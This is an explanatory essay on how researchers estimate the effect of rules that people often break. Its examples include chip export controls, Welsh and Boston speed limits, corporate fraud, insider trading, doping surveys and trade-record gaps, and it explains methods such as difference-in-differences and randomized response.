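# Measuring the Effect of Technology Rules That Are Often Broken

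## How can a rule work when people keep breaking it?

Governments often restrict who may buy, sell or use a technology, and some people ignore the restriction. The United States limits China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Smugglers still sell restricted chips in China. This shows that the controls do not block every sale, but how much they achieve depends on how many chips Chinese buyers would have bought without them. Criminologists, economists and scholars of international law have long studied the same problem with other rules that people break openly.

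### Speed limits

Speed limits are a familiar example. In Great Britain in 2024, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30mph roads and 44% on motorways, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. These figures come from free-flowing stretches without junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras, where drivers can speed if they want to (Road Safety GB, *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024*, 2025). In the United States, the motoring organisation AAA (2025) found that about half of drivers had gone 15mph over the limit in the past month, although 58% believed that doing so would get them caught.

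To learn whether speed limits slow traffic, researchers need a limit that changed. Wales lowered its default limit on residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30mph to 20mph on 17 September 2023. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* cover 38 sites on main through roads, with around 6 million vehicles in each monitoring period. Mean speed fell from 28.5mph in the summer of the change to 25.2mph two years later, and the share of vehicles travelling at 30mph or more fell from 36.1% to 17.3%. Yet only 15.2% of vehicles were travelling at 19mph or less, and almost half were travelling at more than 24mph. Mosalski (2025) reported in *Drivers on Welsh roads 'slower' due to 20 rule* that the authorities had caught 134,473 drivers breaking the new limit by July 2025. The trade journalist Clark (2026) correctly reported in *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales* that compliance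 had worsened further. Drivers were going slightly faster than they had the previous winter, but still about 3mph slower than before the change.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new limit from anything else that might have slowed the traffic. Five sites in Wrexham offer a partial check, because the limit there went back to 30mph in 2025. Mean speed at those sites rose from 25.5mph in July to 27.9mph in September. Transport for Wales warns against generalising from two weeks of data at five sites, and the Welsh Government has commissioned a separate evaluation, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* notes. Still, speeds fell when the limit was lowered and rose when it was raised, which is hard to put down to coincidence.

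Boston cut its default speed limit from 30mph to 25mph in January 2017. *Lowering the speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in Boston* (Hu and Cicchino, 2020) compared speeds there with speeds in Providence, Rhode Island, where the limit stayed the same. Mean speed fell by 0.3%, or less than 0.1mph on a street averaging 30mph. The odds that a vehicle would exceed the new limit fell by only 2.9%, but the odds that it would exceed 35mph fell by 29.3%. An evaluation based only on compliance or average speed would have found almost no effect, even though the fastest and most dangerous driving had become much less common.

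Some effects are small. An older study published by the US Federal Highway Administration compared 100 sites in 22 states where the speed limit had gone up or down by at least 5mph with 83 sites where it had not changed. Drivers' speeds changed by less than 1.5mph.

A lower speed limit also makes some previously legal driving illegal. A Welsh driver who went 29mph in August 2023 and 25mph in October slowed down but began breaking the law. Violations can multiply on the day a rule starts to work, so their number is a poor guide to its effect.

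### What the terms mean

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened over the same period if the rule had not existed or nobody had enforced it. The *effect* of the rule is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual. In Wales, the mean speed in summer 2025 was 25.2mph. If it would otherwise have stayed at 28.5mph, the rule reduced it by 3.3mph. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, as Hu and Cicchino did with Providence.

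The measured effect of a rule can depend on whether we compare it with having no rule or with having the same rule but not enforcing it. *General Prevention* (Andenaes, 1952) describes an example from occupied Denmark. In September 1944 the Germans arrested the entire Danish police force, and an unarmed watch corps replaced it. Reported robberies in Copenhagen, which had averaged ten a month in 1943, soon passed 100 a month. Embezzlement and fraud, where the victim generally knows who did it, do not seem to have risen much. The criminal law stayed in force, and courts punished the robbers who were caught more harshly than before. The episode therefore gives a rough idea of what policing contributed in wartime, but little evidence of what would have happened without laws against robbery.

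*Compliance* is how closely behaviour matches what the rule requires, whatever the reason. *Prevalence* is the share of people, firms or transactions that break the rule, whether or not anyone catches them. The *detection rate* is the share of violations that authorities, auditors or journalists discover. A count of known violations depends on both prevalence and detection, so it can be badly misleading. Andenaes gives the example of Norway, which raised its penalties for sex offences in 1927. Recorded offences rose from an average of 136 a year over the preceding five years to 229 over the following five. He attributed the increase to more reporting and perhaps keener police work, because other recorded crimes had stayed fairly constant and the increase was mostly in the kinds of case that victims and families had tended not to report. Estimating undetected violations requires separate methods.

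*Deterrence* means violations prevented by the expected penalty or cost. It is narrower than obedience, since people also obey out of habit or because they think the act is wrong. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Details 'Growing Acceptance' of Speeding* reported a survey in which 79% of respondents gave avoiding a ticket as a reason for slowing down, and 72% gave avoiding a crash. Only the first reason counts as deterrence, because drivers who fear a crash would slow down even without a speed limit.

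*Displacement* is a shift from the restricted activity to a substitute, another place, or another channel. A company that cannot buy an American chip may buy a Chinese one, or rent American chips in a third country, which analysts call remote access. Displacement makes a rule less effective even when nobody breaks it.

### Three hundred smuggled chips

Suppose investigators find 300 smuggled chips in a country that is banned from importing them and, for simplicity, that they have found them all. The table shows the ban's effect under two assumptions about what buyers would have done without it.

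| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that buyers would have bought without the ban | 1,000 | 300 |
| Smuggled chips that investigators find | 300 | 300 |
| Restricted chips that the ban kept out | 700 | 0 |
| Domestic chips that buyers bought instead | 250 | 0 |
| Net reduction in chips | 450 | 0 |

The visible evidence is the same in both columns. Investigators would find the same shell companies, invoices and photographs of chips on a market stall whether the ban removed 700 chips or none. Better policing would not show which column is correct, because the investigators here have already found everything there is to find. The number in the first row is still unknown, and estimating it takes other evidence, such as what the buyers purchased before the ban or what similar buyers purchase in countries without one.

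The net figure of 450 also depends on the assumptions that a domestic chip does as much work as a restricted one and that the ban caused all 250 domestic purchases. If each domestic chip did half the work, the 250 substitutes would replace only 125 restricted chips, and the net reduction would be 575. Any domestic chips that buyers would have chosen without the ban belong in the counterfactual, and counting them as displacement would understate the ban's effect.

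### Who changes their behaviour

Some of the people a rule covers would have obeyed anyway, some change their behaviour because of it, and some break it regardless. All of the rule's effect comes from the second group, which is the hardest to see. A company that wanted chips but gave up leaves no seizure record, so from outside it looks the same as a company that never wanted any.

Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, described a similar mistake in criminology. Prison officials and psychiatrists who knew many criminals tended to conclude that the threat of punishment does not work. But he pointed out that they had met only people the threat had failed to deter, and that this taught them nothing about people who were tempted and held back. Reporters who trace smuggled chips likewise see the cases where the rule failed and not the people it deterred.

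Statisticians have a vocabulary for these groups, which Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin set out in 1996. It comes from drug trials, as the online tutorial *Non Compliance and LATE* explains. Compliers take the drug if the researchers assign it to them and do without it otherwise. Always-takers get hold of the drug even when the researchers assign them the placebo, and never-takers refuse it in either case. Now let the restricted activity stand for the drug, and permission stand for being assigned to it. People who violate the rule regardless are always-takers. People who would have obeyed anyway are never-takers. The compliers are the people whom the rule changes. (The word is awkward here, because never-takers also show perfect compliance in the ordinary sense.)

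Nobody can tell from outside which group a particular person belongs to, but the size of each group is often easy to estimate. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, 10% of the people assigned to a treatment do not take it, and 10% of those not assigned to it take it anyway. That makes 10% never-takers, 10% always-takers and, by subtraction, 80% compliers. The same arithmetic works for the Welsh roads if the restricted activity is driving at 30mph or more. Before the change, 36.1% of vehicles did so, and afterwards 17.3% did. About 64% would therefore have stayed below 30mph anyway, about 17% reached it regardless, and the new limit changed the behaviour of the remaining 19%. This assumes that speeds would have stayed at their 2023 levels without the new limit, and that nobody drove faster because of it. Statisticians use the term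 "defiers" for people or companies that do the opposite of what they are assigned, such as a company that buys more chips than it needs because it expects a tighter ban.

The groups are not fixed. Under the occupation, Andenaes recalled, many Norwegians who opposed the Germans would take no risk at all, many others would do illegal work when the risk was small, and a smaller core carried on whatever the danger. When the occupiers announced the death penalty for any dealings with illegal newspapers in October 1942, the papers suffered a serious setback, but the work resumed once people realised that the authorities did not mean it. How many people a rule changes depends on enforcement, and a rule with many committed violators may still be able to influence many other people.

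Some people also don't fit into just one group. A company that would have bought 1,000 chips without the rule but smuggles in 300 has both broken the rule and changed its behaviour because of it. When people can break a rule to different degrees, it makes more sense to sort chips or journeys than people.

### The forms an effect can take

The obvious effect of a ban is that buyers get fewer chips, but the buyers in the weak-demand column may have been affected even though they got all 300. Smugglers charge for their risk, so the buyers probably paid more, which left less money for engineers and electricity. The chips may have arrived months late, been older or weaker models, or come without the manufacturer's support. A ban can also shift demand to domestic chips, which can work against the rule's purpose if the extra sales help a domestic chipmaker improve.

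Which kind of effect matters depends on what the rule is for. A one-year delay is a failure if a government wants a country never to have a technology, but it may be all that another government hoped for. A single count of chips would not show whether a rule had achieved its purpose.

### When everybody obeys

The converse mistake is to take good behaviour as proof that a rule works. In the 1990s, scholars whom their critics called the managerial school observed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, responded with an example about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done harm. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, counts about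 the same number of wrong notes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones they can keep. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, though they admitted that any estimate of this would be crude. They also modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and are each tempted to cheat on an agreement to lower them. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Shallow treaties thus need little enforcement, so high compliance without enforcement may only mean that the treaties were shallow.

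Downs and colleagues' evidence on actual treaties is suggestive but open to dispute. They cited research arguing that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. But the arms treaties that ended the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to judge what would have happened without those treaties. That is a fair point, but the same doubt would weaken any conclusion in their own favour. Later research by Hoffman and colleagues gives their view some support. According to a summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, treaties outside trade and finance have often fallen short of their aims, and enforcement is the main feature that negotiators could adjust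 to make them more effective.

The legal scholar Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can be high or low on either. Russia's commitment under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, combined high compliance with low effectiveness. The treaty measured emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, and Russia's emissions had already fallen hugely for unrelated reasons by the time it ratified. Meyer is mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which many states fall short of a treaty's standard but still behave better than they would have without it. His best support comes from human rights, where Beth Simmons found that ratifying a treaty can improve a government's conduct if the country has independent courts and organised domestic pressure. The Welsh speed limit is a simpler example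 of low compliance with a real effect. An AI law that required developers to run only the safety tests they already run would resemble Russia's Kyoto target, because developers would comply fully without changing what they do.

Insider trading and doping are useful comparisons for technology rules because the people who break those rules also profit from it and hide it. Changes in laws, penalties and tests have also given researchers many chances to see how people behave when rules and enforcement are stricter or looser.

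## How can violations that nobody caught be counted?

The number of violations that come to light depends on three things:

caught violations = activity × prevalence × detection rate

Activity is the number of occasions on which someone could break the rule, such as shipments, share trades or athletes competing. Suppose a customs service handles 10,000 shipments of a controlled product in a year, 5% of them break the rules, and inspectors find a fifth of those. The inspectors will report 100 cases. If they report 200 the next year, the share of illegal shipments may have doubled, the share of those that inspectors find may have doubled, or trade may have doubled with both shares unchanged. Cases can also rise while violations fall. If trade stays at 10,000 shipments but better inspections cut the illegal share to 2.5% and raise the detection rate to 60%, the inspectors will report 150 cases.

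Researchers often know the level of activity, at least for legal trade. They can then use the count of cases to calculate prevalence multiplied by the detection rate, but they need other information to separate the two. Economists call the search for such information forensic economics. Eric Zitzewitz's 2012 survey of the field, *Forensic Economics*, covers teachers who cheat on their pupils' exams, road builders who skimp on materials and traders who break United Nations sanctions.

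### A sudden burst of scrutiny

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the aftermath of the Enron scandal to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms in the United States, audited Enron, an energy company destroyed by an accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and they came under suspicion from journalists, investors and short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

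One study compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not. It counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients when these frauds began, so it could make discovery more likely but could not have deterred them. Suppose that frauds emerge at nine in every 100 former Andersen clients and at three in every 100 other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then the other companies also had nine frauds per 100, of which six are still hidden. The normal detection rate is then three divided by nine, or one-third.

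The real ratio varied with the type of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud, and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two most, because a new auditor would be looking for those problems. Together they give a detection rate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives a total of about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

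They describe this as a lower bound on fraud, because the new auditors and journalists probably missed some. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be about 0.27 and the prevalence nearly 13%. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited, which would raise detection in the comparison group and make the normal detection rate look higher than it is.

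The assumption that the two groups were equally dishonest matters more, because an error there could push the estimate either way. If Andersen's clients were already more dishonest, that would explain some of the extra frauds found among them, and fewer frauds would be hidden at other companies. Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000. They also repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring, although the later period had only 53 shareholder lawsuits, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

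The 10% figure also has two limitations that the confidence interval does not cover. It applies a detection rate estimated from accounting misconduct to securities fraud in general, and using the ratio for shareholder lawsuits would give about 7%. Its "fraud" cases are also allegations that companies settled out of court, usually without anyone proving intent, so the figure is a lower bound only if most of those allegations were sound.

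### Modelling the crime and the detection together

Few rules have an event like Arthur Andersen's collapse to help reveal hidden violations. *Detection-controlled estimation*, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990, uses ordinary differences between cases instead. In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) applied it to illegal insider trading, the trading of shares on important information that the public does not have. They collected data on US prosecutions concerning 365 mergers and acquisitions and 88 earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016.

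For each announcement, the model estimates the probability V that somebody traded illegally beforehand and the probability D that the authorities detected and prosecuted the trading if it happened. The chance of a prosecution is V × D. The chance of no prosecution is 1 − V × D, which covers both announcements with no illegal trading and those with undetected illegal trading. V depends on factors such as how easily the shares trade and how far the price jumped on the news, because insiders can hide better in a busy market and profit more from a big surprise. D depends on factors such as the regulator's budget, the number of prosecutions over the following year, and unusual trading just before the announcement. A computer then finds the weights on these factors that best explain which announcements led to prosecutions.

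The method needs some factors that affect only the crime or only its detection. Patel and Putniņš argue that an insider decides to trade before knowing how prices and volumes will look on the eve of the announcement, so those patterns can attract the regulator's attention but cannot influence the decision. But insider trading can itself cause unusual prices and volumes, which makes them a doubtful way to isolate detection. Patel and Putniņš rely on this effect when they test their results by checking whether there was unusual trading before the announcements that the model flags as suspicious.

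Even good factors of this kind leave a gap, as an invented example shows. The table gives the share of announcements that lead to a prosecution.

| | Small regulator's budget | Large regulator's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that are hard to trade | 1% | 3% |
| Shares that are easy to trade | 2% | 6% |

Insider trading seems to be twice as common in the easily traded shares, and detection three times as likely with the large budget, but the four numbers don't determine how common insider trading is. It could affect 10% of announcements in the other shares and 20% in the easily traded ones, with detection rates of 10% under the small budget and 30% under the large one. Insider trading rates of 20% and 40%, with detection rates of 5% and 15%, would produce the same four numbers. To choose between such explanations, the researchers have to assume a particular mathematical curve that turns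 the characteristics of an announcement into probabilities. Patel and Putniņš re-estimated their model 17 times with different factors and definitions, and the results changed little, but they used the same curve each time.

Their main estimates are that insider trading occurred before 19.8% of mergers and 5.1% of earnings announcements. The detection rate was about 14% for both. They conclude that there is at least four times as much insider trading as is prosecuted.

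The merger figures are not quite consistent. Authorities prosecuted insider trading in 5.4% of the mergers, more than a quarter of the estimated 19.8% in which it occurred. A detection rate of 14% would have produced prosecutions in under 3%. The true amount of insider trading could therefore be either about four times or about seven times the prosecuted amount, depending on whether one uses the model's estimate of its frequency or of the detection rate.

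The earnings estimate has a bigger problem. Prevalence of 5.1% and detection of 14% imply prosecutions for about 0.7% of announcements. At that rate, the 88 prosecuted announcements would have come from about 12,000, the number that 145 companies would make in 21 years of quarterly reports. The three exchanges in the study listed thousands of companies. The model must therefore greatly overstate the prosecution rate, so its prevalence figure, its detection figure or both are too high. One possible reason is that Patel and Putniņš fitted the model to samples in which 10% of the announcements had led to prosecution, a far higher share than in reality. The one-in-five figure for mergers is a reasonable rough estimate, but the one-in-20 figure for earnings is much less reliable.

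### Asking people who have reason to lie

Researchers can also ask people whether they break a rule, but rule-breakers have a reason to deny it. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner suggested using chance to keep each person's true answer private. Schröter, Studzinski and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models*, used a version of his idea to ask recreational triathletes about doping. Each athlete thought of a relative or friend's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, such as whether that birthday was in the first half of the year, and otherwise answered the question about doping. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and could not know which question it answered.

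They can still estimate the total, because they know roughly how many people answer each question. Let *p* be the chance of getting the doping question, *q* the share of people who would say yes to the harmless one, and *d* the prevalence of doping. Then:

share answering yes = p × d + (1 − p) × q

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

d = (share answering yes − (1 − p) × q) / p

Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 548 say yes. About a third, or 400, should have answered the harmless question, and about half of those, or 200, should have said yes. The other 348 yes answers come from the 800 athletes who answered the doping question, so the estimated prevalence is 348 divided by 800, or 43.5%.

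Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues used this method in 2011 at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), they estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the biological tests at the two events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works. Comparing these figures doesn't give a detection rate, because the survey covered twelve months, while a test can only find a substance that is still in the body or has left a trace there. But unless the survey was badly wrong, the gap is far too large for timing alone to explain, and the tests are a poor measure of doping.

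The method assumes that people understand the instructions, follow them and tell the truth once the procedure protects them. Dopers who still say no push the estimate down. Athletes who tap an answer at random push it towards 50%, which is too high if the true figure is below 50%. For example, if 20% of athletes dope but 30% of all athletes answer at random, the formula gives 29%.

### The dispute over the 2011 athletes

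Andrea Petróczi, who had worked on the 2018 study, later published much lower figures for the same events. They come from a second survey that ran alongside the first, not from a reanalysis, as some accounts say. The second survey gave athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true about half the time, so athletes who do not dope should report two on average, and those who do should report three. The overall average minus two is therefore the prevalence. The averages were about 1.8 at the World Championships and 1.9 at the Pan-Arab Games, which would imply a negative prevalence. Many athletes must have reported too few true statements, and the dispute is about why.

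In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) assumed that some athletes ignored the true total and picked one of the lower answers at random, because a low number looks safer. On this assumption, they estimated that 32% of athletes at the World Championships did not follow the instructions, and that 21.2% had doped, compared with 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. A different assumption fitted the Pan-Arab answers better, but the researchers rejected it as implausible because it implied that nobody there had doped.

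Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes may have lost count. The athletes had to add up the true statements in their heads and then enter the total on another screen. If each true statement had about a 73% chance of being counted at the World Championships and 80% at the Pan-Arab Games, the same answers imply that at least 36.7% and 39.9% of athletes, respectively, had doped. At the Pan-Arab Games, both surveys also included a question about vitamins and other supplements. The table shows all the results side by side.

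| | World Championships: doping | Pan-Arab Games: doping | Pan-Arab Games: supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% | – |
| Unrelated-question survey | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Counting survey, if some athletes picked low answers | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Counting survey, if athletes lost count | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |

The answers alone cannot show which assumption is right. The low-answer model fits the answers from the World Championships better, and the lost-count model fits those from the Pan-Arab Games better. Ulrich and colleagues simulated answers from 1,000 athletes, 55% of whom doped and all of whom sometimes lost count. The low-answer model fitted those answers closely but estimated that only 11.2% had doped, so a good fit is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

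Other studies suggest that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements, which matches the unrelated-question survey and makes the counting survey's 8.6% hard to believe. This strongly supports Ulrich and colleagues, but athletes have little reason to lie about vitamins, so accurate answers about supplements do not prove that they were honest about doping. Petróczi and colleagues also describe a study by James and colleagues that gave the same athletes both kinds of survey. The two surveys produced similar estimates for the use of supplements with hormonal effects, at 59% and 63%, but for doping the unrelated-question method gave 55% and the counting method 13%. The counting method can evidently work on some questions, so its failure at the Pan-Arab Games is weaker evidence against the method in general.

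More than three-quarters of the athletes at the World Championships would have had to tap answers at random to turn a true 21.2% into 43.6%. Random answers could not raise a lower true figure to 57.1%, because they pull the result towards 50%. Petróczi and colleagues' explanation would need some other kind of mistake, such as athletes saying yes to the wrong question more often than chance would suggest.

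Surveys of other athletes mostly give lower figures. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that hid individual answers and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year, with an interval of 8.9% to 21.1%. Four of its researchers also wrote the 2022 paper. Its sample ranges from schoolboys to internationals, so the estimate is weak evidence about doping at a world championship. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports past-year use of 6.5% to 9.2% from direct questions, which give dopers no special protection and probably produce underestimates.

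For the 2011 events, the unrelated-question figures are more believable than the low counting figures, although a true prevalence of 30% would not be surprising. The unrelated-question figures are not estimates for elite sport in general or for athletes today. In all the surveys, doping was several times as common as positive tests. At the Pan-Arab Games, the lowest estimate was about three times the share of tests that came back positive, and at the World Championships it was about 40 times. These comparisons do not show whether testing reduces doping.

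### Two records of the same shipment

When goods cross a border, both the exporting and the importing country record them. For each type of product, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004) compares the value that Hong Kong recorded as exports to China with the value that China recorded as imports from Hong Kong. Importers in China could save money by declaring less than they brought in. Hong Kong charged almost no duties, so exporters there had little reason to lie.

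The raw gap between the two records is a poor measure of evasion, because they would differ even if everyone were honest. Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values do not. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Officials may put the same product under different codes. Many goods that pass through Hong Kong were made elsewhere, and the two sides may disagree about which country they came from.

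Fisman and Wei looked instead at how the gap changed with the tax. Importers should be more tempted to cheat on higher-taxed products, but those products should not have systematically higher freight costs or longer shipping delays. They found that the gap grew by about 3% for each additional percentage point of tariff and value-added tax. At that rate, a tax ten points higher would make the value China recorded roughly a quarter lower relative to Hong Kong's record. The gap was also larger when a similar product had a lower tax, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as the lower-taxed product. It is hard to think of an innocent cause that would produce both patterns, so the study is convincing evidence of evasion, though a less exact measure of its total.

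The comparison assumes that innocent causes of the gap between the two trade records do not vary with the tax rate. It also misses goods that appear in neither record, such as cargo that leaves Hong Kong at night by speedboat. It is harder to apply to export controls, because a chip smuggler has to deceive the exporting country. Fisman and Wei could trust the exporting country's records, but those are the records a chip smuggler has most reason to falsify.

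### From hidden violations to the effect of a rule

Even a complete count of violations, such as the count of the 300 smuggled chips, cannot show how many the rule prevented. If exactly 10% of large companies commit securities fraud in a typical year, the law might have reduced the figure from 11% or from 40%.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts after Enron, at a cost that Dyck and colleagues estimate at $19.9 billion a year. They calculate that cutting the share of fraudulent companies from 10% to 9% would have justified this cost by saving investors about $25 billion a year, but they cannot tell from their data whether the Act achieved that reduction.

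Patel and Putniņš come closest to measuring an effect. After the SEC began in 2010 to pay people who report wrongdoing, the estimated share of earnings announcements with insider trading fell from over 10% to below 5%, while the detection rate rose from about 15% to about 35%. These earnings estimates are the less reliable part of the study, but they illustrate the formula well. When crime halves and detection doubles, the number of cases barely changes, so anyone watching only prosecutions could have concluded that the programme did nothing. The programme may not have caused the whole fall, however, because stock markets were also recovering from the financial crisis.

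## Which comparisons show what would have happened without the rule?

Researchers can compare outcomes under the rule with those in an earlier period, in another place, or in a group left out of the rule by chance. Some comparisons are much more convincing than others, but rule-breaking weakens them all because people may hide what they do or move it elsewhere.

### Before and after

The weakest design compares outcomes before and after the rule. It assumes that nothing would have changed without the rule, and the estimated 3.3mph reduction in Wales relies on this assumption. The assumption is usually wrong in a fast-growing market. If a country's chip purchases doubled every year until a ban and then stayed level, a before-and-after comparison would show no effect, although the ban may have halved purchases.

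The comparison also needs a measure that works equally well before and after the rule. A ban pushes some trade out of the official records, so recorded imports can fall while buyers get as many chips as before.

Buyers who stockpile before a ban cause another error. Suppose they normally purchase 100 chips a month, learn of a ban three months ahead, double their orders, and stop buying when it starts. Comparing the three months before the ban with the three months after suggests that it removed 200 chips a month, twice what the buyers normally purchased. In fact they bought 600 chips over those six months, the usual number, and the 300 spare chips covered their needs after the ban began. Researchers can avoid this error by taking their baseline from before the announcement and adding up all purchases since.

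### Comparing the change in two places

*Difference-in-differences*, a stronger design, compares the change in a place with the rule to the change over the same period in a place without it, as Hu and Cicchino did with Boston and Providence. The invented figures below show recorded chip imports in two neighbouring countries, one of which comes under a ban.

| | Year before the ban | Year after the ban | Change |
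|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Country without the ban | 500 | 800 | +300 |

The ban seems to have cut chip imports by only 100, from 1,000 before it to 900 after. But a neighboring country's imports rose by 300 over the same period. If the first country's imports would also have risen by 300 without the ban, they would have reached 1,300, so the ban reduced them by 400.

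Comparing changes in a place with the rule to changes in a place without it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if there had been no rule. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers usually check whether the two places followed similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends support the assumption but cannot prove that they would have continued without the rule.

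The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of chips or the same percentage. Imports in the second country rose by 300 chips, or 60%. If the first country's imports would also have risen by 60% without the ban, they would have reached 1,600 chips, and the ban's effect would be 700 chips. The four numbers aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, but data from earlier years might help if both countries' imports had been growing by similar percentages or by similar numbers of chips.

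Smuggling can distort the result twice, because each diverted chip is missing from the banned country's total and wrongly added to its neighbour's. If traders in the neighbouring country bought 100 of its 800 chips for buyers in the banned country, then the banned country really received 1,000 chips and its neighbour kept 700. The true changes are zero and +200, so the ban's effect is 200 chips, half the original estimate. A nearby country with similar buyers is often the best guide to what would have happened without the ban, but smugglers are also likely to work from there.

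When no single country is similar enough, researchers can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several. Suppose a country's imports in the three years before a ban were 100, 110 and 130. One comparison country imported 60, 80 and 120, and another imported 140 each year. Neither is a close match alone, but their average is exactly 100, 110 and 130. If they import 160 and 140 in the year after the ban, the synthetic control's imports are 150. If the country with the ban imports 120, the estimated effect is a reduction of 30.

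The method assumes that a weighted mixture of countries that matched the country with the ban beforehand would have kept matching it if there had been no ban. With three years of data and dozens of candidate countries, a computer can find a good match by luck, so a match over a longer period makes the estimate more believable. Researchers also test the estimate by pretending that each comparison country had the ban and measuring the gap between that country and its own mixture. If there are 19 comparison countries and the real gap is larger than all of theirs, luck alone would produce that result about one time in 20. Smuggling through a country with a large weight would spoil the estimate, but leaving out every likely transit country may leave too few countries to make a good match.

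### People just inside and outside a limit

Many rules apply only above a certain size or level. If a law covers companies with 50 or more employees, those with 49 and those with 51 should otherwise be much alike, so a clear difference in their behaviour is probably due to the law. This holds only if companies cannot choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A company that dislikes the law may stop hiring at 49, or claim to have 49 employees when it has 55. The comparison would then be between companies that avoid the law and companies that do not mind it.

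Economists call the pattern this avoidance produces *bunching*. Suppose there would normally be about 100 companies of each size, but 180 report having 49 employees and the sizes just above are short by 80 in total. The law has probably led about 80 companies to report 49 employees, assuming that the number of companies at each size would otherwise have changed smoothly across the threshold. Bunching does not show whether those companies stayed small or lied about their size.

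*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' reports with independent measurements of factory emissions in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential have to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. Independent engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The cluster just below the limit was therefore mostly a result of false reporting, rather than of factories cleaning up just enough to pass or the regulator setting the limit where most of them already were.

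The auditors had evidently made up many of their figures. Some factories were also far cleaner than the auditors reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000.

### When enforcement changes

Governments tend to send more police to places with more crime, so comparing places can make it look as if police cause crime. Researchers therefore look for changes in enforcement unrelated to how people were behaving. In February 2003, Oregon laid off 35% of its state highway troopers solely because of budget cuts. DeAngelo and Hansen (2014), in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, found that citations fell sharply while road deaths and injuries rose. They estimated that $309,000 of spending on state police prevents one death.

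The change in enforcement affected both how people drove and how often speeding was detected. Anyone who judged drivers by the number of speeding tickets would have concluded that they had become more careful. Deaths are a much better measure, because states count them whether or not a trooper was nearby.

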